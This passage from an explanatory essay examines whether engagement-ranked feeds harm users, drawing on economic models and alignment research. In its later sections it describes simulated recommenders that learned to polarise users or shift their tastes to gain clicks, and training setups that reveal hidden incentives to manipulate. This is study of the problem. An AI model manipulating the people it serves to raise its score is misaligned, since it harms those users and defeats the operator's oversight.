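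The other important assumption is that the service is free and earns money only from the user's attention. If she could pay, the platform would offer the feed she likes best, because she would pay most for it. In the invented example, the woman would pay up to 6.5 to have the short feed instead of the long one. If advertising earns the platform 0.05 a minute, it would lose 1.25 by switching. Any price between 1.25 and 6.5 would leave both of them better off, but a free service cannot charge it.

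Hébert and Zhong also apply their model to a teacher who wants a student to learn as much as possible, when the student only wants to pass a test. The teacher keeps the student at work until studying is barely worth the student's time. Many people would approve of this teacher, although the mathematics is the same as for the platform. The platform's strategy is harmful only if the standard is the user's own view of how she should spend her time.

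### A user in two minds

Unlike Hébert and Zhong's rational user, many people regret the time they spend on feeds. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, attribute this regret to a conflict within the user. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. The platform in their model wants its users to be happy, but it can see only what they do.

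The user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and only the considered side's preferences count as what she really wants. She looks at items one after another. Each is worth v to her considered side for as long as it is still interested, and after each item there is a probability q that it remains so. Each item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, an item hooks her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next one whether or not her considered side wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the moreishness of the content. On average,

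items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted to see, and the second covers those she saw because she couldn't stop. Her considered side knows what a visit is usually like, and stays away if the net value is negative. Suppose that an item is worth 3, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.8, so that she wants to see five items on average. The results then depend on how moreish the feed is:

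| Chance that an item hooks her (p) | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Her engagement peaks at 15 items, when p is 10/11 and her net value is zero. As the platform makes its content more moreish, her engagement therefore rises steadily until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

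You can't tell from session length alone whether a change has helped her. If the platform finds more interesting material and she wants to see seven items instead of five, she views seven and gains 14. If it instead raises p from 0 to 2/3, she also views seven but gains only 8. Engagement is a good guide to her welfare when nothing on the service is very moreish and all the items are similar in value. It can also mislead when she isn't impulsive at all, for instance when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough.

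For the well-meaning platform in the model, the worse feed results from a metric error. An operator that sells advertising could run the same feed and get what it wanted, and it would have little reason to find out what its users thought. The two operators would behave identically until one of them learned this. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest, for example, asking people after each session how satisfied they are or how long they had meant to stay. If satisfaction first rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. An operator's response to these findings would show whether its feed reflected a metric error or its own objective.

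Creators can also eliminate users' gains from a feed without any help from the platform. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement and can improve their posts or add tricks that attract clicks. If all users are alike, creators add tricks until users gain nothing. In that case, engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendations would if the content has some value to them before anyone improves it. With two types of user, either method can be better for users.

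### What a better feed would cost the operator

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) finds that a platform can lose very little by giving users a better feed. In its model, the platform shows a user two items at each visit, and she chooses one or leaves. Popular items have a fairly high value for everyone, while niche items disappoint most people and delight a few. Engagement measures only whether she chose something. If the people who love niche items are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never shows niche items, so it never learns who those people are.

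Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing each user one popular and one niche item. It drops the niche item once her choices suggest that she is not among the few. The cost depends on how much weight the platform gives to the next visit relative to the present one:

| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
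| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

Users choose something on about 84 per cent of visits when shown only popular items, so delighting a user can add little to engagement, although it adds a lot to what she gets from the visit. A patient platform loses little because it needs to show unwanted niche items for only a short time.

The gain is this large largely because Besbes and colleagues assume that niche items have an average value of zero across all users. The fewer users like a niche item, the more those users must value it. If one user in a hundred likes it, it is worth 99 to that user, compared with 1 for a popular item. Nearly all the extra value goes to these few people. In simulations with less extreme tastes and a platform that knew less about them, Besbes and colleagues still found that ignoring niche items often left users much worse off and gained the platform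 very little engagement.

Even a small loss may deter an operator. If Meta's revenue fell in proportion to engagement, 1.2 per cent of its 2025 revenue would be about $2.4 billion, more than it will pay the states in an average year under its settlement. For a more patient operator the loss almost disappears, and refusing the change begins to look like a metric error, because the company is making its users worse off for almost no gain.

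A better feed also has to be one people will use. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives each item an enrichment, its real value to the user, and a temptation, its immediate appeal. The user chooses the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, including options outside the platform. For example, one of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

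Suppose the user gives the two qualities equal weight. A documentary with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 1 scores 5, and a thriller with 4 and 8 scores 6. Her alternative, scrolling through another app, has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6, so it scores 3.5. The platform should recommend only the documentary, because if it also offered the thriller, she would choose that and get an enrichment of 4 instead of 9. But if the other app's temptation is 10, scrolling scores 5.5 and beats the documentary, so the platform should recommend the thriller. For a student who ought to be revising for an exam, the best policy may be to recommend nothing, but an operator that earns money by the minute has no reason to do that.

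Anwar and colleagues' recommender outperformed recommenders that didn't account for temptation, in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. The researchers think it suits YouTube and Netflix better than social networks, where people see a post almost as soon as the feed shows it and hardly choose what they view.

Users might try to train the feed themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides whether to open an item, but whose impulsive side decides how long she stays. If a tempting item holds her for 30 minutes and a rewarding one for 10, she has to refuse the tempting kind more than two-thirds of the time before the rewarding kind brings the system more engagement. With each refusal, she gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Only users who look far enough ahead find this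 worthwhile, and the system steers the rest towards the items that bring it the most engagement. A small, deliberate signal of dislike, such as an extra click, makes the task much easier. But the system has to take the signal into account, and the European Commission doubts that TikTok's does so when users press its "not interested" button.

### Costs that fall on other people

All these models measure only harm to the user, so they leave out externalities. Suppose the woman's reading makes her town's politics slightly more bitter, which harms each of 1,000 neighbours by 0.01. The total harm is 10, more than the 8 she gains even from the short feed. Neither she nor the operator has any reason to take that harm into account. A feed that served her perfectly would still harm others, a possibility that Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter also raised.

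Users who stay on a platform can also make leaving it worse for others. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 college students how much money they would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real payments. If everyone else stayed, the students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok at once, and $10 for Instagram. Many students used services they would rather did not exist, because being the only one without them was worse.

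The woman in the invented example uses the long feed because it is better than leaving, and we assumed that life without the app was the same whether or not other people used it. For the students, the service had made life without it worse, so a person could gain $59 from staying and still be worse off than if the company had never existed. But the study valued whole services, including messages from friends, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking or whether a better feed would solve it. College students may also feel more pressure to join in than older people do.

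### Advertising and subscriptions

The idea that paying with money would improve the feed resembles the point about subscriptions that Ted Sanders, the Netflix engineer, made under Vendrov and Nixon's essay. In the invented example, a woman who opens the app 20 times a month gains 160 a month from the short feed and 30 from the long one, so a subscription company could charge much more for the short feed. With advertising at 0.05 a minute, the short feed earns 20 a month and the long one 45, so the company would prefer the long feed even though the user and the software are the same.

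These figures also suggest that subscriptions should be more profitable, yet the largest feeds are free. Hébert and Zhong note that providers that charge, such as the New York Times, generally have far fewer users than free services, but their model doesn't explain how providers choose between charging and being free. A social feed has another reason to be free, because each user gets less from it if her friends won't pay to join.

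Sanders also asked what it would mean if Netflix recommended the programmes people said they wanted and more subscribers cancelled. He wrote that they might really prefer not to subscribe, but he thought this was unclear. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the answer depends on whether a person's considered side or impulsive side decides whether to renew.

Netflix's history is a reason for caution. Another participant in the thread recalled that ten years earlier its recommender had seemed to aim almost entirely at high user ratings, which had made good films much easier to find, and that the company had since moved to measures that served him less well. This is one customer's impression, but Netflix was a subscription business throughout. Anwar and colleagues report that its former chief executive, Reed Hastings, has described it as competing with anything people do to relax, including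 sleep. A subscription company also cares about hours, because someone who has stopped watching will probably cancel. It has less reason than an advertising company to lengthen a session that is already satisfying, but no more reason to consider harm to other people.

### Competition, exit and regulation

In Hébert and Zhong's model, the user has only one platform. If a rival app offered the woman the short feed, the first app would have to match it or lose her, and it would match it because an operator would rather have 20 minutes of her time than none. Competition would then restore her gain of 8, but only if she can compare the apps, her friends are on both or willing to move, and she chooses according to her considered preferences.

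If the impulsive side chooses, competition can make matters worse. In the documentary example, a more tempting rival forced even a well-meaning recommender to offer the thriller. Luis von Ahn, the creator of the language app Duolingo, has acknowledged a trade-off between teaching people and keeping them, according to Anwar and colleagues. This supports Ivan Vendrov's suspicion that a monopoly might behave better than companies competing for people's attention.

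Being able to leave the service protects users only weakly from a worse feed. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the threat that users will quit constrains the operator only when users are about to gain nothing from the service. The students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok would have been worse off if they had left on their own. Acting together while staying on the service may not help either. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) considers users who coordinate their reactions to change what the system recommends, and concludes that their campaign helps the platform if its payoff is total engagement, because the campaign increases engagement.

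Regulators could restrict the feed directly, but some restrictions would have no effect. A two-hour daily limit, like the one for teenagers in Meta's settlement, wouldn't affect a feed that people use for 45 minutes a day. A percentage tax on advertising revenue wouldn't change the operator's choice either, because 45 minutes of use would still earn more after tax than 20. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item that has little value and doesn't draw users into scrolling further. Their model implies that reminders do little in a feed that people can easily leave, but may shorten sessions and raise users' net value in a very moreish one.

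A rule that applies to everyone is better suited to the students' problem. Meta has agreed to silence teenagers' notifications during school hours by default, so a student who misses a message can expect her friends to have missed it too. She loses less than she would if she alone switched off her phone. But the rule covers only Meta's services, and students may face the same pressure on another app.

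### Testing the models

The models show that a company can profit from a worse feed, but not that any company does, and their assumptions are hard to check from outside. Hébert and Zhong's most extreme prediction is that users gain nothing. This isn't literally true of the students Bursztyn and colleagues studied, who would otherwise have left for almost no payment. The students may have valued contact with friends, which the model omits, or the companies may lack the knowledge and control that the model assumes. The prediction could still be roughly right for the last half hour of a long session, which nobody in the study had to value separately.

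Hébert and Zhong's profit-seeking platform and Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning one would both produce long sessions of little value, so observing such sessions doesn't reveal what the operator wanted. To separate harmless engagement from harmful engagement, a researcher would need to know how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths and compare their answers with what the operator earned. Cunningham and colleagues found that several companies already survey users about single posts, and these companies could also ask about whole sessions.

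## Models in which the ranking system departs from the company's wishes

In the economic models, the operator gets what it wants and its users lose. In other models, the ranking system doesn't fully carry out the operator's wishes. This can happen through metric error, where the operator leaves some of its own goals out of the objective, or through an unforeseen route, where the system raises the objective by a means that nobody planned. If either happened in a real feed, the feed would not simply have done what its owner wanted.

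### Goals missing from the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several things but can describe only some of them to an AI system. In one example, the designer of a feed cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer gives the system an objective that includes only revenue and quality. All four goals draw on the same limited space in the feed and the same limited attention, which the model represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four quantities at 100.

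A feed that served the four goals of revenue, quality, variety and well-being equally would score 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and quality raises each of them to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from a chronological or random feed with plenty of variety and well-being. As the system optimises its two goals, the designer's total rises for a while, levels off, and then falls below where it began. This happens whichever two goals the designer puts in the objective.

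A hypothetical example shows when maximising watch time starts to work against the company's wishes. Suppose a company divides 100 units of feed space between posts that raise watch time (w) and posts that build trust in the service (t), and values the result at √w + √t, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The feed starts with w at 20, and the company tells the system to maximise watch time.

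| Watch time (w) | Trust (t) | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The instruction helps the company until w reaches 50. Further increases in w hurt the company, and beyond 80 it is worse off than before it gave the instruction. Watch time, the system's own measure, rises at every step, so it doesn't show the harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which this must happen. When both hold, maximising any fixed objective that omits some of the designer's goals eventually makes the designer worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, however the system goes about it. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns usually ensure. It would fail if the company valued the feed at w + t, because the company could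 then trade all its trust for watch time and lose nothing. The second condition is that at least one omitted goal can fall far enough. In the example, trust stops at zero, so the company can't end up with less than 10. If something kept trust from falling below 30, the system would have to stop at w = 70, where the value is 13.8, and the company would still have gained.

The goals in the theorem are the designer's own. A company that cared only about watch time would have left nothing out of its objective, and w = 100 would be what it wanted. Users would lose just as much, but the cause would be the operator's choice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that a mismatch between engagement and values such as truthfulness contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. These harms are an example of metric error only if the company held those values. The designer in their example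 cares about the community's well-being as much as about revenue, and people who think feeds do what their creators intended would dispute that assumption first.

A company that cares only about profit can still make this mistake, because it needs people to come back. The long-running tests suggest that feeds have not reached w = 100 by that standard, since ranking still benefits the company. But Facebook's removal of quality signals eventually lowered activity, which suggests that ranking without them went past the best point for the company.

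### Why it matters that the operator can change its mind

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applies to an objective that never changes, but real operators revise theirs. They show that revision can protect the designer. At any moment, the designer should ask for the goals that would add the most value if given another unit of the shared resource. In the example, with w at 20, one more unit of watch time adds about 0.11 to the company's value and giving up one unit of trust subtracts about 0.06, so the company should ask for watch time. At w = 50 the gain and the loss are equal, and the company should stop asking for more.

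The guarantee holds only if the system doesn't move too far between reviews. Suppose it raises watch time by 10 units a week. A company that reviews the objective every week will stop at 50, with a value of 14.1. One that waits seven weeks will find watch time at 90 and a value of 12.6, less than it started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell must also assume that the system cuts trust only when doing so raises watch time. Without that assumption, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch the system off at once.

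They also consider a system that must leave every omitted goal as it was. This prevents the damage, but in the example it prevents any gain too, because watch time can grow only if trust falls. Such a system is also hard to build, since the designer would have to protect goals that it couldn't list or measure.

Companies have made revisions of this kind, as when YouTube replaced clicks with watch time and Facebook eventually stopped counting angry reactions. But the model assumes that the designer can see the state of the world at each review, and a company often can't. Weekly reviews would not have helped in Facebook's test of quality signals, because activity rose before it fell.

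Engagement can rise because users are unhappy. Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, simulated a network of people who either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them. People ask for a new contact only when their present one is a cheat, and each change of contact counts as engagement. A recommender that always suggested cheats produced the most engagement, while one that always suggested cooperators produced the least, because satisfied people stopped asking. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally left the network worse off than those trained to increase cooperation, though not always.

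### How a system can gain by changing its users

In all these cases, the system pursues its objective by choosing posts that score well. Russell claims that it can also raise its score by changing the people it serves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making people easier to predict.

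A system can also become more accurate without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that it predicts clicks correctly 90 per cent of the time for 50 users and 60 per cent of the time for another 50, so that its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. If half of the second group get bored and leave, its accuracy rises to 80 per cent, although its predictions for the remaining users are no better than before.

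Krueger and colleagues distinguish between present, revealed and pursued incentives. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if training would lead the system to learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience. It is pursued if the system actually behaves that way. A feed trained only on the next click may be able to raise its score by changing its users but never learn to do so.

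Krueger and colleagues then show how easily training can reveal an incentive by accident. They built a game in which a selfish move gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next turn, and trained programs to maximize only the current turn's reward. The programs almost always learned to make the selfish move, as intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and, at intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, the programs often learned to give up points now for more points later. The reward had not changed, but copying the most successful programs had made later points matter, much as happens when a company keeps whichever version of a feed did best in a test. Even without any selection, a common form of reinforcement learning that was set to ignore future rewards learned to give up points now for more later in three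 of five runs.

Their second experiment used a simulated news feed. Each time the feed showed an article, the reader's interest in that topic grew, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. A small neural network learned to predict clicks, with or without the same selection among 20 copies. With selection, it became accurate sooner, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. In most runs the audience ended up with only one type of reader. Selection increased these changes only in networks that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues stress that the simulation would have changed readers even without selection.

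### Simulated feeds that polarise and then satisfy

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) models a system designed to plan ahead. It recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. The simulated users range from strong left to strong right. The strong left user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the other side, they become more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

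The system learned a three-stage strategy. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested posts to identify the user's political side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposite side, although few people clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed posts from the user's own side, which the user was now much keener on. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users but left the centrist alone, because provoking them brought no gain. It also applied the strategy to four users who were not part of its training.

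Whether this strategy increases clicks depends on how strongly each post affects the user. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks from the strong left user. Suppose the feed instead begins with eight right-wing posts, each of which multiplies the user's chance of clicking on later left-wing posts by 1.08 (an invented figure). The eight posts bring 0.8 clicks, the chance rises from 40 to 74 per cent, and the other 22 posts bring about 16.3 clicks, for a total of 17.1. If each post multiplies the chance by only 1.01, the total is 10.3, which is fewer than the original 12. The strategy breaks even at an effect of about 3 per cent per post. Over 300 posts instead of 30, the break-even effect falls to about a quarter of 1 per cent, because the higher chance of clicking applies to many more posts, so a system that plans further ahead can gain clicks from a much weaker influence on its users.

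Nobody has measured the size of that influence on a real feed, and its direction is uncertain. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the backlash on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, however, people who switched to a feed with more conservative posts became more conservative on average. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding news from politically varied sources reduced polarisation. The two experiments didn't isolate the effect of posts from a user's opponents, but neither found the general backlash that the strategy depends on.

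Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a much cruder system, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stayed with whichever source had done best. It performed about as well as the manipulative one. They find this worrying, because training settled on the harmful strategy every time even though a fairly harmless one worked nearly as well. But it also means an operator who noticed the problem could have fixed it with little loss in performance.

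Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a wider range of tastes. Their simulated users adapt their tastes to what they expect to be shown, an idea from economics. Users whose tastes lie in two regions of the space of possible tastes choose less randomly, so a system can get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one system on immediate engagement, one on total engagement over time, and one on total engagement with a penalty for changing users' tastes. To measure the change, they scored the items users chose by the users' original tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

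| System | Engagement | Same items, by original tastes | Same items, by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Total engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Total engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 per cent, and users ended up choosing things that, on average, they would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted system also changed its users, but less. The penalty largely prevented the change. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised system and also lower than with the short-sighted one, which an operator would notice.

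The researchers could measure all this because they had set the simulated users' tastes themselves. A real operator sees only clicks, so they also trained a model to infer tastes from past behaviour and predict how a new system would change them. The model ranked the systems in the right order but understated the problem. It estimated that the items chosen by users of the far-sighted system scored 1.28 by those users' original tastes, but the true figure was −0.08.

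### What the simulations take for granted

In all three simulations, the researchers designed the users to be open to influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose conditions in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive to manipulate people, and that not every real setting will be like that. The results are good evidence that a system will find and use ways to influence users if its training rewards it for doing so, but they are no evidence about how often real people can be influenced in this way.

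Users may also resist the feed's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that the feed influences them and consume less in response. They can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions and still get some value from the service. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly considers people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences, but it also cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations closely, sometimes even random ones.

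Some researchers now simulate users with language models instead of hand-written rules. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated viewers received recommendations only for action and horror films, and came to rate those genres more highly, especially after scrolling through more than 20 pages. The researchers say the result needs more validation. The language model may also have learned from human writing that familiarity breeds liking, in which case the simulation would repeat that theory rather than test it.

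### The search for a real case

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Later work has come closer to measuring it, but no published study appears to have shown a deployed feed learning to change its users' preferences because doing so raised its score.

The best-documented ranking system that might depart from its company's wishes is a YouTube recommender from 2019, trained with reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. It could therefore be rewarded for what someone watched later the same day, but not for changing their tastes in a way that increased their viewing months later. The reported gains in watch time were below 1 per cent. The published results include a five-day comparison but no record of how the system's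 behaviour changed during training, so they can't show whether it had learned to influence people.

*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examined whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder over time for readers to change their preferences, as one would expect if the company profited from predictable customers. The study could use only a biased fraction of the data that Amazon's system uses. Even a clear increase in difficulty would not establish the cause, since recommendations may become narrower simply because the system has learned more about each reader.

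A field experiment on live users comes closest to showing a ranking system depart from the company's wishes by an unforeseen route. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a temporary campaign on a platform whose ranking system keeps learning from its users. It proposes that the system had underestimated people's interest in some kind of content and rarely showed it, so people had little chance to reveal that interest. The campaign showed them more of it, and their reactions gave the system data on preferences that had been hard to learn. A temporary intervention could therefore change what the system recommended afterwards.

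On this account, the campaign uncovered tastes that people already had. That looks much like a change of taste, because in both cases people start watching something they didn't watch before. But if the account is right, users the system knew less about should react more strongly than users it already knew well. This could help to tell the two apart, because there would be no obvious reason to expect it if tastes had changed.

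### What record would show it

Kasirzadeh and Evans provide a useful standard of proof. A system exploits its influence if it makes different recommendations from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't affect people's preferences. No outsider can run that comparison, but an operator could approximate it by training a second copy of the system on simulated users whose tastes stay fixed, then looking for recommendations that only the original makes. The strongest evidence would be recommendations that give up clicks now, as in the test reallyeli proposed in the thread about Russell's claim. The operator would still have to rule out harmless reasons for giving up clicks, such as sparing people notifications that annoy them.

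It would also need evidence that people had changed. Large companies already collect some of it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes a long experiment in which Netflix kept a control group on its old recommender while other users received a series of improvements made in 2025. The researchers had records of what each person was shown and played. To run the test that zdgroff proposed, Netflix could afterwards give both groups the same recommender. If the difference in their choices soon faded, that would suggest the new system had only been better at finding what people liked.

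Hao's anonymous Facebook researcher described part of such a record when he said that his team had tracked users' growing polarisation. But the comparison with a system that couldn't benefit from the change is missing, so the findings also fit reallyeli's simpler explanation.

### When the operator finds out and does nothing

Suppose a company's ranking system begins polarising people in January, staff prove it in June, and executives leave the system running until December because engagement is high. Until June the harm arose in a way the company had not foreseen, and afterwards the company chose to let it continue. The diagnosis can therefore change without any change to the software.

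In practice, it is hard to date the point at which an unintended effect becomes the company's choice. One team may report the effect before the people with the power to act have read about it, and a first finding may be too uncertain to act on. A remedy may also be expensive or unproven. Carroll and colleagues' penalty reduced engagement by 30 per cent in a simulation, and it depends on unreliable estimates of people's preferences. An operator who keeps the system for a few months to check the result and build a fix has not made the same choice as one who ignores the finding. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests a remedy that would not require abandoning long-term training. The operator would compare how people's preferences develop under its system and under a baseline, and cap both the total difference and the size of any single shift. A company that knew of the effect and rejected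 such a limit could hardly claim to be surprised by it.

If an unforeseen route counted as a company's choice only once the company knew about it, a company could avoid responsibility by running no tests. Companies do sometimes leave such questions unanswered, as Meta's unused plan for an audit shows. But researchers have been publishing warnings about this mechanism for years. An operator that trains a feed on how its users behave months later can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the general danger, even if it didn't foresee the particular effect. It has chosen to take the risk, which is worse than making an innocent mistake but not as bad as choosing the harm.

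The executives' decision in June covers only the effect they were told about. The same training, with the same reward for what people do later, could lead the system to change people in another way. If the company stopped the system from polarising people, the system might learn to keep them up late, because that makes them less selective about what they watch. Nobody would have chosen this effect, and the company would have to discover it too.

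## Whether a feed that obeys its owner counts as misaligned

When executives learn that a ranking system polarises people and leave it running, the system is doing what they want. Some people conclude that such a feed is no example of misaligned AI at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its principal wants.
2. A feed's principal is its operator.
3. The feeds pursued what their operators asked for.
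4. Therefore the feeds were aligned, and the fault for any harm lies with the operators.

The claim that feeds pursued what their operators asked for has good support. The published designs fit it, and no public record shows a live feed evading an instruction. But the argument that these feeds were aligned defines alignment by what a principal wants, so it must also assume that operators asked for what they wanted. That assumption fails when the metric they chose doesn't match what they wanted.

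The conclusion also joins two claims, that the operators are to blame and that the feeds were aligned, but the first can be true without the second. If a ranking system kept showing dieting posts to children against its instructions, it would be misaligned, and the company would still be at fault for releasing a system it hadn't tested properly, just as a carmaker is at fault for brakes that fail.

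### Whom the feed should agree with

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three ideals of alignment in the research literature. Under "task reliability", a system is aligned if it does what its developers intend. Under "social judiciousness", a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. Under "takeover avoidance", which grew out of fears about very powerful future systems, a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world.

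The argument about feeds assumes task reliability. Jha and colleagues mention recommenders that maximise clicks, as their designers want, but that some researchers still call misaligned with values such as truthfulness. Those researchers needn't dispute any fact about the software. They are also judging more than the software, because the social ideal covers the system together with the setting in which people use it.

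People who agree that alignment is with a principal can still disagree about who the principal is. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, allow it to be either the operator (direct alignment) or society at large (social alignment), a distinction Korinek also used in his Brookings brief. In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximise engagement on a social network, then finds out that it increases political polarisation. They classify this as a failure of social alignment if he carries on, and as a failure of direct alignment if he is dismayed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

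Whether the feed is aligned with Mark therefore depends on his reaction, which nobody could discover by inspecting the code.

Users could also claim to be principals, since they rely on the feed to choose for them. They don't set its objective, but a doctor owes patients her best judgement even when an insurer pays her and they have no say in the amount. Whether users are owed anything similar depends on what law and custom should require, not on who wrote the ranking formula.

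### One feed under several definitions

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, counts an AI system as aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He gives the example of an assistant who buys apples because he believes H likes them, when H really prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because the definition depends on motive, not success. On this definition, a feed that harms its users, for example by keeping them up late reading quarrels, is not misaligned if its operator approves.

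Metric error resembles the case of the apples in that the company got taps when it wanted loyal users. The difference is that the assistant would switch to oranges on learning the truth, while a ranking system keeps maximising taps until somebody changes its objective. It doesn't try to find out what the operator wants, which Christiano expects of an aligned system, so on a strict reading it is misaligned. He adds, however, that the question may be meaningless for a system that can't recognise or communicate with its operator, and most ranking systems fit that description. One could therefore hold that a feed is neither aligned nor misaligned with its operator, and only happens to serve the company while the company wants taps.

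Christiano's wording has also varied. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), he said a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what "we" want, and described a typical bad case as a system working at cross purposes to humanity. If "we" means humanity, a feed that does what a careless company wants could be misaligned. Korinek and Balwit find the same ambiguity in several other definitions, including Russell's.

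Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use a much broader standard. They call a system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans, including the designer, the user and anyone else affected. By this definition, the feed is misaligned even if its operator is satisfied with it.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what an agent earns for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Designers of reward functions have similar difficulties. Some also release a system with a reward they know is incomplete, planning to revise it as they learn more.

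Economists have shown that the best response to an incomplete contract is sometimes to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of each decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to Facebook, where optimising for clicks may damage long-term engagement. For them, "selling" Facebook to its news feed would mean giving the algorithm the full range of values that users and advertisers, and therefore Facebook, care about. This would be a good remedy for metric error but not for operator's choice, because a company doesn't always care about what its users care about. In the economic models, an algorithm that owned the company would still choose the 45-minute feed over the better 20-minute one.

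In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) define recommender alignment as agreement with the goals of users, designers and society as a whole. They give clickbait as one of the earliest recognised cases of misalignment. These goals can conflict, so the definition needs a rule for trading them off. The paper describes a food delivery charity where drivers, donors, recipients and staff each built a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how to allocate deliveries, and the participants judged the result fairer. Nobody has tried this method on a feed for billions of people who disagree about politics.

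The philosopher Iason Gabriel has discussed a wider range of standards. Korinek and Balwit, who refer to him, mention a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what the person's choices show), informed preferences, interests and values. Some of these give odd results for the feed. If clicks are the choices that count, a feed that maximises clicks is close to perfectly aligned with users' revealed preferences, even when users regret the time they spent on it.

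The table shows which diagnoses would make the harmful feed misaligned on each standard.

| Standard | Operator's choice | Metric error | Unforeseen route | Disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator wants (Christiano) | No | Yes, on a strict reading | If the operator would object | Yes |
| The operator's instructions (Gabriel) | No | No | No | Yes |
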